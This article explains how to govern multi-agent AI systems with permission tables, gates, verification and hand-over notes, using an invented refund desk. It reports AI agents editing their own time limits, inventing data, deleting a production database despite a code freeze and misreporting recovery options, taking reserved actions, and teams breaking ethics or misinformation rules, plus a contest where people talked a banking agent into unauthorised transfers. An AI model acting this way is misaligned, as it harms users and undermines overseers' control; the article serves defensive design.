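# Organisational rules for systems of several AI models: permissions, escalation, verification and postmortems

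## What it means to govern a group of AI models like a team

Organisational rules for AI systems set out who may do what when several AI models share a job, and are adapted from rules in human workplaces. A company that employs people to pay refunds limits who can release money, sends odd cases to a manager, has a second person check the sums, and investigates the causes of bad payments. It can write similar rules for language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce more of it) that do the same work. Much of the current advice on such systems starts from this comparison, which is only partly accurate.

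### Agents, tool calls and multi-model systems

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and tools to act with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a model repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the result. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department.

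An agent reaches the outside world through tool calls, which are requests to do something beyond producing text, such as reading a file, running a command or paying money. The model writes each request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and the details. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. Because the model doesn't carry out the action itself, other software can intervene after the request and before the action. The strongest rules for agents depend on this ability to intervene.

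In a multi-model system, several agents, running on the same model or different ones, divide one job between them. Usually one agent, the coordinator, splits the job into parts and hands them out. The agents affect one another through messages, structured requests between programs, or files they all read and write. A developer can also start many copies of an agent from one set of instructions, with each copy working from its own store of text. Businesses had built few such systems by mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies ran many agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools, in which a coordinator starts several worker agents in parallel. The consultation covered a selection of firms and was not a survey, but it suggests that most advice on governing these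 systems goes beyond what people have learned from using them.

AI safety filters screen a model's text for insults, private data or dangerous instructions. They do little to control an agent, whose actions can cause harm even when its text is harmless. For example, an agent can write "Your refund is on its way" after paying the refund twice or sending it to a stranger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises organisations to control what an agent can do and worry less about perfecting its reasoning, much as a firm leaves an analyst free to think but restricts who can authorise large spending.

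The report's example is The AI Scientist, a 2024 research system whose developers let it run code with little isolation from the rest of the machine. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to intervene. In another, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code that set the limit. A filter for offensive text would not have caught any of this. Caps on processes, storage and running time that the agent could not edit would probably have contained it. However, according to the same report, caps that are too tight make the agent no longer worth having.

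### Five kinds of rule

Permissions define which actions each agent may take, often in a table of roles and tools. Escalation means passing a case to a human or model with more authority or ability before the work continues. Verification requires a second party to check the work, and citation requires an agent to name the record or document behind a claim so that others can look it up. A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes intended to prevent a repeat.

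A rule of this sort can be stated or enforced. A stated rule is written in an agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". An enforced rule is applied by a gate, ordinary software outside the models that checks each proposed action before it happens and that the agent cannot alter. In this example, the gate blocks the payment if the refund is larger than the price. A stated rule works only as far as the model interprets it as its author meant it. Reid and colleagues call the difference between the intended meaning and the model's interpretation the specification-execution gap, and they add that agents can lose track of their task as an interaction grows long. A gate has neither problem, but it can apply only rules that a programmer can turn into a test. A rule such as "be patient with customers who have had a bad week" cannot be turned into one, so it has to stay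 in the instructions.

Approvers are also easy to confuse with verifiers. A verifier, which may be a person, a model or a plain program, decides whether work is correct, while an approver decides whether a proposed action may happen. Suppose a refund has been calculated correctly, but the company has frozen payments to that customer during a fraud inquiry. The verifier should pass the calculation, and the approver should still refuse the payment. Unlike a verifier, an approver needs authority as well as competence, and somebody has to answer for how the approver uses that authority.

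### Where the rules come from

The oldest of these ideas is separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a consequential action may not also authorise it. It comes from accounting. If the clerk who requests a payment can also release it, one dishonest or careless person is enough to lose the money. If a second person must release it, a thief needs an accomplice, and the second person can catch an honest mistake. The rule is still current. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by the US Government Accountability Office, gives priority to controls that prevent a loss over controls that detect it later, and treats segregation of duties, another name for the same rule, as part of designing those controls.

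Researchers developed organisational rules for software agents well before language models. These agents were programs with explicitly coded goals, and the researchers wanted to keep a group of them working towards a common purpose without dictating every move. *Towards a Model of MultiAgent Systems' Organization* (Hannoun, Boissier and colleagues, 1998) defined a role as a collection of missions, and a mission as four sets, any of which could be empty, containing goals, plans, actions and resources. A mission with only goals left the agent free to choose its own means, and every further entry narrowed that freedom. Links of authority, communication or acquaintance between roles determined which agents could control, talk to, or hold information about which others. *MOISE* (Hannoun, Boissier and colleagues, 2000) added groups to the roles and links, and tested the model on the administration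 of a master's programme with software assistants.

An extension called MOISE+ defined the permissions precisely and attached them to roles, never to individual agents (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002, *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations in Multiagent Systems*). In its notation, per(role, mission, time) means that whoever plays the role may take on the mission in the given period, and obl(role, mission, time) means that the player ought to. An obligation implies the matching permission. Authority over another role implies the right to communicate with it, which in turn implies acquaintance. In the paper's running example, a football team, the coach has authority over the players and the leader may also play as a back.

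MOISE+ also contains an early software form of separation of duties. Roles are incompatible by default, so an agent in one role may take another only if the designer has declared the two compatible. A designer who writes nothing about "proposes payments" and "authorises payments" therefore seems to have kept them apart. But compatibility is transitive. If the proposer may also act as a filing clerk, and the filing clerk may also act as an authoriser, then the proposer may authorise payments, even though nobody declared those two roles compatible. Human organisations develop the same sort of loophole when staff keep their old access rights as they change posts.

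Hübner and colleagues left open whether an agent would obey. *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) takes up that problem and separates two mechanisms, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation uses infrastructure outside the agents to prevent a forbidden action. If a group may have only one leader, for example, a second agent's attempt to take the role fails. Enforcement happens after an agent breaks a norm. The system detects the breach, then somebody evaluates it and decides on a sanction. Detection can be automatic, but evaluation and judgement need deliberation. People now use "enforced" for a rule that a gate applies in advance, which Boissier and Hübner called "regimented".

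*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that sorts rule violations by type after they occur. Some acts of disobedience lead to a sanction and are also treated as a sign that the rule may need reform, while trolling leads only to a sanction. This assumes that sanctions affect the agents, which is doubtful for language models.

### Where the comparison with human teams holds, and where it breaks

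Reid and colleagues name four practices that carry over from human organisations. The first is least privilege, which means giving each role the fewest permissions it needs. The second is separation of duties, so that no single agent both initiates and approves a consequential action. The third is keeping an audit trail, a record of who did what. The fourth is investigating suppliers and counterparties before relying on them, which for agents includes the model's vendor. All four were made for imperfect actors, and none depends on the actor's internal reasoning, so a read-only login restricts a confused model as well as it restricts a careless clerk.

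Even separation of duties needs some care when it is transferred from people to AI models. A human cashier who gets a payment request from a colleague without signing rights may well ask who approved it. Language models have had little training in doubting whoever instructs them, so an agent with payment rights may carry out a request from an agent without them. The second agent has then in effect used a right it doesn't have, although the duties are formally separate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The 2026 report's remedy is to check authority again at every privileged action and never to treat a message from another agent as proof of authority.

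The first limit of the comparison with a human team is that AI models work faster than people. An error can spread through a chain of agents before a person has opened the alert, and cases pile up when a procedure relies on people reading each one at their own pace. Reviewers who face a steady stream of requests begin to approve them by reflex. Reid and colleagues conclude that automatic guardrails have to take over more of the oversight.

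Fifty copies of one agent are likely to misread a badly worded policy in the same way and at the same time, whereas fifty clerks would misread it in different ways and some would ask about it. Testing each agent individually is not enough, because errors also arise in the interactions between agents, and some experiments have found teams of models that behave worse than one model alone.

Reid and colleagues retell a case from mid-2025 that shows how an error can become established in a group. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system, four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list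 existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. This is a single anecdote from an experiment with loose controls, but it counts against the easy remedy of mixing models from different developers, because this group was already mixed and the false belief still spread.

AI agents also cannot be deterred in the way employees can. Much workplace policy works only because people expect consequences, and an employee has a name, a record and a job to lose. An agent may exist only for one task, and the threat of dismissal or liability does not affect it. In the words of the 2026 report, "an AI is not sanctionable". The operators of the AI Village eventually banned o3 after months of invented information, but the ban addressed an existing problem and does not deter any agent. It seems to follow that rules which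 human organisations leave to conscience and the threat of discipline need to be enforced by gates wherever possible, and that a person has to answer for each agent's actions and guardrails, as a manager answers for a team.

Reid and colleagues also warn that messages between agents can drift into forms that people cannot read. This is the most speculative of the breaks. Today's agents mostly write in human language because they learned from it, but further training for efficiency could change that. A simpler problem already exists, which is that the reasoning behind one decision may be spread across the records of five agents. Each record is readable, but no single log contains all the reasoning.

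### The refund desk

In an invented example, an online shop runs a refund desk with four agents. The coordinator receives each request and divides the work. The records agent can read customer files but cannot change them. The payments agent proposes refunds but cannot pay them. The verifier checks the proposals. It runs on a different developer's model from the other three, in the hope that it will not share all their mistakes. Every tool call goes through a gate, and only the gate holds the credentials for the shop's payment account. A human supervisor is responsible for the desk, and in the simplest version every proposed refund goes to her for approval.

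The shop controls all of this, including the choice of vendors, so it can set every rule itself. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They caution that it ends where a customer uses their own agent to write to the desk, since the shop does not control that agent.

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The coordinator opens a case and sends the order number to the records agent. The records agent makes a tool call to read the order, and the gate allows it because the agent's role includes reading orders. The file shows a price of $48, delivery three days ago and no earlier refund. The records agent returns those facts in fixed fields, along with the file's reference.

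The coordinator passes the fields to the payments agent, which proposes refunding $48 to the card that paid for the kettle. The verifier opens the order file itself, compares the price, card and delivery date with the proposal and the shop's returns policy, and marks the proposal correct. The supervisor reads the customer's message, the proposal and the verifier's result on one screen and approves the refund. The gate then checks that the payments agent made the proposal, that the amount does not exceed the price, that nobody has refunded this order before, and that the supervisor approved this exact version of the proposal. It releases the $48 and logs the payment with the supervisor's name. The coordinator tells the customer the money is on its way.

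## Dividing the work without losing the rules

An online shop could give its whole refund desk to one agent instead of four. Every split adds a hand-over where a rule or a fact can be lost. A designer therefore has to decide first whether to split the job, and then how to carry its rules into every part.

### When one agent is better

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of test tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They kept prompts and tools the same and gave teams and single agents matching computing budgets, so that a team could not do better simply by doing more work.

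On average the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Judging from the records of the runs, the difference seems to depend on whether agents can work on parts of the task at the same time. A question about a company divides naturally into news, official filings and operations, which three agents can research in parallel. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent built one such object in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

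Whether to add agents also depends on how well one agent already does the job. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and a team of equals still improved on it by 5.6%. On command-line tasks, it succeeded only 34% of the time, and adding a coordinator made the result 19% worse. The threshold also comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and a newer model may do alone a job that once needed a team. It makes sense to measure one agent on the job first, and again whenever the model changes. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by a single agent, to isolate that agent's benefits and drawbacks.

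A company may split a job to make theft harder as well as to improve performance, since separation of duties needs at least two parties. Kim and colleagues measured whether tasks got done, not whether theft became harder. A company may reasonably accept a slower desk in return for that protection. This justifies separating proposing from authorising, but not dividing the proposal itself among three agents.

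### How mistakes spread in different team structures

Kim and colleagues tested four ways to organise a team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and collects it. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct messages between workers.

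| Structure | Error amplification (one agent = 1) | Extra tokens | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% | +57% | −70.0% | −14.9% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% | +74.5% | −41.5% | −5.4% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | +73.1% | −39.1% | −2.1% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% | +80.8% | −50.3% | −3.1% |

The last three columns show the change in performance compared with a single agent. The token column shows the extra tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, that the team uses at the same level of performance.

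The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for one agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, such as efficiency and overhead, error amplification no longer predicted performance. The independent teams also had no step for comparing outputs, so they represent an extreme case. The ranking in the table is only weak evidence that a coordinator can stop mistakes before they reach the final result.

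There is less evidence on team size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams developing applications used fewer tokens per agent as they grew to about eight members and more per agent beyond that, while total use kept growing. These token counts don't show whether a mistake spreads further in larger teams.

### What a team of well-behaved agents can lose

A team of agents can finish a task but break a rule while doing it, and success rates won't show the violation. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked for such violations by giving the same jobs to one agent and to a team running on the same model. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

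Ten of the twelve jobs were consultancy tasks that asked for a business proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable customers often come from poorer households and certain minority communities, who refinance often and pay late fees. This task is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. In the team version, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate the discussion itself, so role-play alone is less likely to explain the results.

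The other two jobs were software tasks. A project manager agent split each into tickets for coding agents, which asked one another for approval. One task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views while keeping misinformation low, although false articles tended to be more popular in the data. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues scored both by running the finished code on new data.

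Shen and colleagues had seven models from different developers grade the proposals. The graders gave 1 to 7 points for business value and 1 to 7 for ethics. Shen and colleagues adapted the ethics rubric from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and they stress that the ethics score therefore measures how closely a proposal follows one company's specification.

The teams' proposals were better for business but less ethical. Across the ten consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn nearly full marks for ethics. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues give scores for the bank example in a blog summary, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. One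 team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, selling them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators.

Model graders might simply reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. The model graders had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the gap was smaller for the human raters than for the model graders. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how closely two raters would have agreed.

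### How the rules disappear

In one news-recommendation run, a rule was lost when the work was divided among agents. The brief limited misinformation to 5% of the recommended articles, but the document describing the team's finished system gave the target as 20%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which contradicted both documents by favouring misinformation. It added 0.7 times an article's misinformation score to 0.3 times the system's confidence and put the highest totals first. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent's formula lowered an article's rank as its misinformation risk rose, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation, still above the 5% limit.

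In another run, the coder responsible for the evaluation script had no instructions about misinformation and devised a method that maximised it. The coder asked a colleague to approve the script. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm for its own part of the system but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the ticket without comparing it with their own work.

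In the consultancy teams, the failures came more from how the agents interacted. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, carried them out, while agents with a wider view sometimes raised ethical objections in emails that the others often ignored. When an agent refused to take part, its colleagues stopped writing to it and passed their contributions to one another, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from those who had agreed to help. Agents also deferred to their colleagues. They tended to answer an unethical suggestion by adding a caveat or a compliance step, which left the suggestion in the proposal. The outcome resembled diffusion of responsibility in human groups, where each member tends to do less about a problem because others are present, though the cause inside the models may be different.

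The two kinds of task also differ in where the rule came from. The software brief stated the limit on misinformation, but the team lost that instruction. The consultancy brief never told the agents to refuse predatory lending, and the single agent's restraint came from its training. If a company relies on a model's judgement for unwritten rules, that judgement may weaken when several copies share the job. Copying the brief into every sub-task won't prevent this, because the brief doesn't contain those rules.

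Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and contact lists. None of these changes improved the trade-off between business value and ethics, and teams with a hierarchy or a central hub scored slightly lower on both. The agents' instructions mattered more. Even a few agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics lowered an otherwise ordinary team's ethics score without a matching gain in business value. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, one agent scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the loss came from going from one agent to two. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that a central coordinator may catch ordinary mistakes, but it seems not to protect a rule it hasn't been told to check.

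More review is a natural remedy to consider. The list of contributions in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* mentions experiments in which simple review failed to close the gap, but neither the results nor the appendix reports them. The only review the paper describes is the coders' approval of one another's tickets, which was part of the original design. This shows that a colleague can approve work that breaks a rule, but leaves open whether a reviewer explicitly told to check that rule would do better. Shen and colleagues leave monitor agents and constraints on the whole organisation to future work.

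### How far the result applies

The ethics gap between teams and single agents depends heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the gap on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, the gap remained because the newer model raised the scores of single agents and teams by about the same amount. The researchers suspect that extra safety training for agents explains the improvement, but they could not confirm it. Even with Opus 4.5, some team proposals in two scenarios, about a car plant and an election, scored very low for ethics. Such outliers matter to a desk that handles thousands of cases, even when the average score is good.

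The OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap between single agents and teams, because of weaknesses in the models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so their teams were frequently worse at the business task than one agent. The tasks were also designed to put profit and ethics in conflict, and that conflict is less sharp in most office work.

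This evidence supports testing the whole team, on the model it will use, with cases that tempt it to break a rule. Testing one agent on the same cases gives a useful comparison. The evidence does not show that teams behave worse in general. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the broader point that a group may not have the same safety properties as its members.

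### What each hand-over must contain

Shen and colleagues did not test a format for hand-overs, so a designer has to infer one from the failures they recorded. The coder received no instructions about misinformation but needed them, although the evaluation script may have looked purely technical. Every hand-over should therefore include the rules for the whole job, word for word, since a 5% limit can become 20% when an agent restates it. The harness can attach the text automatically so that no model can summarise it.

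An agent also needs the purpose of its part of the work. If its only instruction is "calculate the projections", it cannot detect that the projections depend on trapping poor borrowers in debt. The note should cite the records behind its facts so that the recipient can look them up. Any objection should stay attached to the case until someone with the authority to settle it does so and gives a reason. The note should also specify what the recipient must return and when to send the case back unfinished. Without that option, an agent trained to be helpful may well produce something anyway and add a caveat.

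In a longer note, the rule that matters may be easy to miss. It is better to limit the attached list to rules that cover the whole job and have the gate check every rule that a program can test. In the news task, the team had articles with fact-checked labels, so a program could have counted the false ones among the top 50 on a labelled sample and blocked any release in which they exceeded 5%.

### Who owns a rule that covers the whole job

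Even if every agent has read a rule, somebody has to check the finished work against it. Shen and colleagues note in their summary that no agent in the software teams kept track of the ethics goal for the whole system. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post about an informal experiment, describes a team drifting in a similar way, though a single agent given the same scenario did not. Its author speculates that a team could have an agent whose job is to "keep the state", meaning to maintain a correct picture of the whole.

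The coordinator is the obvious candidate to own the rules that apply to the whole job, because it sees every part. But it is also instructed to finish the job, and in some of the software runs the project manager wrote tickets without clear constraints. It is safer to give each whole-job rule one named owner who sees the complete result and all open objections and can stop the release. If the coordinator is the owner, the gate should hold the final result until the coordinator has recorded an answer for every rule on the list. A person should still be accountable for that list. This doesn't settle how much to trust the owner's own check, especially when the owner runs on the same model as the workers and may share their errors.

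### Two hand-over notes at the refund desk

Reading an order and working out a refund is a short chain of steps, closer to the Minecraft task than to financial research. One agent could probably do it at least as well as four. The shop divides the work to keep proposing, checking and paying separate, so it has no reason to divide the calculation further.

Suppose a customer has bought a kettle and a toaster as a set for $60. Separately they cost $48 and $32. She writes that the toaster gave her an electric shock. She wants her money back for it and will keep the kettle. Two of the shop's rules apply. A customer who returns part of a set gets that part's share of the price paid, which for the toaster is 32/80 of $60, or $24. The supervisor must also deal with any report of a shock or injury before the case closes. The coordinator sends the payments agent this note:

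> Refund the toaster on order 7731. Price $32, faulty. Customer is annoyed, so please be quick.

Everything in the note is true. The payments agent proposes $32, which is $8 too much, and the amount passes the gate's checks because it is below the $60 the customer paid and nobody has refunded the order before. The verifier may notice the set price when it opens the order file, but the file doesn't mention a shock, and the coordinator has reduced the shock to the word "faulty". The supervisor has the customer's message on her screen and could catch both errors, but she would have to redo the coordinator's work.

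The repaired note is longer:

- Task: propose a refund for the toaster on order 7731. The customer is keeping the kettle.
- Purpose: the customer reports an electric shock from the toaster and wants her money back for it.
- Facts: she paid $60 by card for the set. List prices are $48 for the kettle and $32 for the toaster. The file shows no earlier refund. Source: order file 7731.
- Rules, copied from the policy: "A customer who returns part of a set receives that part's share of the price paid." "The supervisor must deal with any report of a shock or injury before the case closes."
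- Open concerns: electric shock. The coordinator has told the supervisor, who has not yet replied.
- Return: the amount, the calculation and any rule that you could not apply. If the facts and the rules conflict, send the case back without an amount.

The records agent supplies the facts and the harness inserts the rules, so the coordinator writes only the remaining lines. The payments agent now proposes $24 and shows the calculation. The coordinator owns the list of rules and open concerns for this case, and the supervisor answers for it. Once the supervisor approves the refund, the gate can release the money, but it keeps the case open until she records what she did about the toaster.

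## Setting who may do what

A hand-over note can make sure that an agent has read the rules, but not that it will follow them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but no technical control enforced it, and the agent deleted the production database, which holds a live app's data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent that could experiment could also destroy live data.

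The damage was limited. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. The app was only a demo, though heise online put his lost work at about 100 hours. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still affect it indirectly, because publishing an app copies structural changes from the development database, which can include deleted tables.

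Amazon and the Financial Times give different explanations for an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts the newspaper's report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was changing. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

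Amazon may well be right about the cause, and its explanation supports stricter permissions. If a role cannot delete a live environment, neither an AI agent nor an engineer using that role can delete it by mistake. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a form of separation of duties.

### Writing the table

A permission table should start from actions, because a list of agents doesn't show what each can do. The designer writes down every tool call the system can make, separates reading from writing, and splits any tool that covers several actions. A tool that runs commands can both list files and erase them. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company makes such distinctions in its own use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex may view proposed code changes and inspect running software without approval, while other rules can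 block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

Each action is then assigned to the role that needs it, and the gate blocks anything the table does not list. Without this default, every agent could use a new tool until somebody forbade it. When one rule allows an action and another forbids it, the forbidding rule should apply, whatever their order in the file. In Codex, for example, network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An administrator who turns it on can limit it to listed domains, and a ban on a domain overrides any permission.

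The table also needs conditions that the gate can compute. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a refund example as part of the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls before they run. The gate first checks that the agent's credential is active and covers refunds, and that a refund policy exists. It then refuses the request if the amount exceeds the agent's limit, or if the currency or reason code is not on the agent's list. It also refuses if the policy is missing or the authorisation service doesn't respond, which engineers call failing closed. In Uchibeke's measurements, the check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

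A credential, the digital key that an agent presents with a request, should cover one task and expire when the task ends. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that a thief should not be able to use it from another program, that the operator should be able to revoke it promptly, and that every privileged action should be traceable to the chain of parties that delegated it. Codex's cloud version removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot leak them.

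Finally, the designer checks that the table keeps duties separate and that no agent can change its own limits. Codex, for example, can write in its working folder but can only read the subfolder that holds its own settings. OpenAI's administrators also set requirements that staff cannot override. One requirement permits only two modes for the sandbox, the operating-system limits on the files and networks that Codex can reach. It excludes the mode that removes the sandbox. OpenAI has published the configuration but no measurement of how much harm it prevents.

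A gate with permissive rules blocks very little. The company Uchibeke founded, which develops the system, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, with high limits and no restriction on recipients, they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, but the gate blocked only 5 of the 586 requests that reached it. All 879 attempts on the hardest level failed, but that level gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it could not have made a legitimate transfer either. The result suggests that people could not talk their way past the gate, but it does not show that a policy loose enough to be useful would be safe.

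### When one agent acts for another

Delegation can unintentionally widen permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) rejects the simplest arrangement as a breach of least privilege because it gives each helper all the authority of the person who started the job. *DelegateGuard* (2026) says the usual fault is that a sub-task inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long.

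When a helper acts for another agent, it is safer to allow only actions that the requester may ask for and the helper may carry out. If R is the set of actions the requester may ask for and H is the set the helper may carry out, the gate allows only R ∩ H. The right to ask for an action has to be separate from the ability to do it. Otherwise, a coordinator would need access to order files, which it doesn't otherwise use, just to ask a records agent to read one. The gate must also get the requester's identity from the harness, not from the agents' messages.

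*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when limits are passed on only through agents' messages. It set 600 office tasks in which the user wanted some work done but reserved other actions for approval. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. Nobody attacked the system, so any overstepping came from the agents' own attempts to finish the job. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and teams with three levels in 19.8%. Networks of equals stayed below 1%, but they completed 86.1% of the tasks, against 97.1% for the supervised teams. The deeper teams also had more agents and more hand-overs, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

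One remedy, checking each pending tool call against the user's original request, reduced unauthorised actions for all six model configurations and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Another, passing down a policy that each agent could narrow but never widen, blocked up to 54.5% of the required calls and cut completion by up to 36.3 points. One likely reason is that when an agent drops a necessary permission, no agent further down can restore it. This doesn't refute the principle of narrowing permissions, but it seems better for the gate to keep the original grant and check every call against both that grant and the table.

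Xu and colleagues also describe a failure from July 2026, in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. A sandbox limited to the project folder would probably have prevented it.

### The refund desk's table

The shop's table lists who may carry out each action and which agent may ask for it. The gate refuses everything else.

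| Action | Who may do it | Who may ask for it | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's messages | Coordinator, supervisor | – | The case is open |
| Read an order file | Records agent, verifier, supervisor | Coordinator | The order belongs to this customer |
| Propose a refund | Payments agent | Coordinator | The proposal names this order |
| Mark a proposal correct or wrong | Verifier | Coordinator | The verifier has opened the order file |
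| Approve a refund | Supervisor | Coordinator | The verifier has marked this version correct |
| Release the money | Gate | – | The supervisor approved this version, the amount is no more than the price paid, the money goes to the card that paid, and there is no earlier refund |
| Order a replacement | Coordinator | – | It is the same item and costs $50 or less |
| Send a goodwill voucher | Coordinator | – | It is worth $10 or less and is the only one for this order |
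| Write to the customer | Coordinator | – | The address is the one on the order |
| Close a case | Coordinator | – | The supervisor has dealt with every safety report |
| Change payment details, the logs or this table | Nobody at the desk | Nobody | Always refuse |

When a case opens, the gate gives each agent a credential that covers only its own role in that case. The credential expires after 30 minutes or when the case closes, and the gate can issue another if the work takes longer.

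Suppose a customer returns a $48 kettle. She writes that she has cancelled her old card, that the refund should go to a new one, and that the accounts team has already agreed. The payments agent knows that the gate pays only the original card. It tries to help by asking the records agent to replace the card on file, and the records agent sends the request. The gate then takes these steps:

1. It reads the records agent's credential, which is valid for this case and has not expired.
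2. It looks up "change payment details" in the table and finds that nobody at the desk may do it.
3. It refuses the call and logs the case, both agents, the action and the reason.
4. It returns the reason to the coordinator, which sends the case to the supervisor.

The supervisor can then verify the customer's identity by phone and arrange the payment outside the desk. Even if a careless engineer had given the records agent permission to change cards, the request would have failed because the payments agent is not allowed to make it. The gate also takes the original card from the payment company's record of the sale, which none of the agents can edit.

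### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

This table still allows combinations of actions that nobody at the shop authorised. For example, the supervisor approves a $48 refund for a cracked kettle, and two days later the coordinator orders a replacement. Each action passes every check, but together they give the customer her money back and a free kettle. To prevent this, the gate keeps a running total of refunds and replacements for each item in an order and blocks any action that would take the total above the price paid.

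Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure with a live agent in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. In 22 of 60 runs, each of the agent's disclosures passed the check on single actions, but together they exceeded what the user had consented to. A guard that considered the actions together eliminated the failure, while one that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of such failure, so susceptibility also depends on the model.

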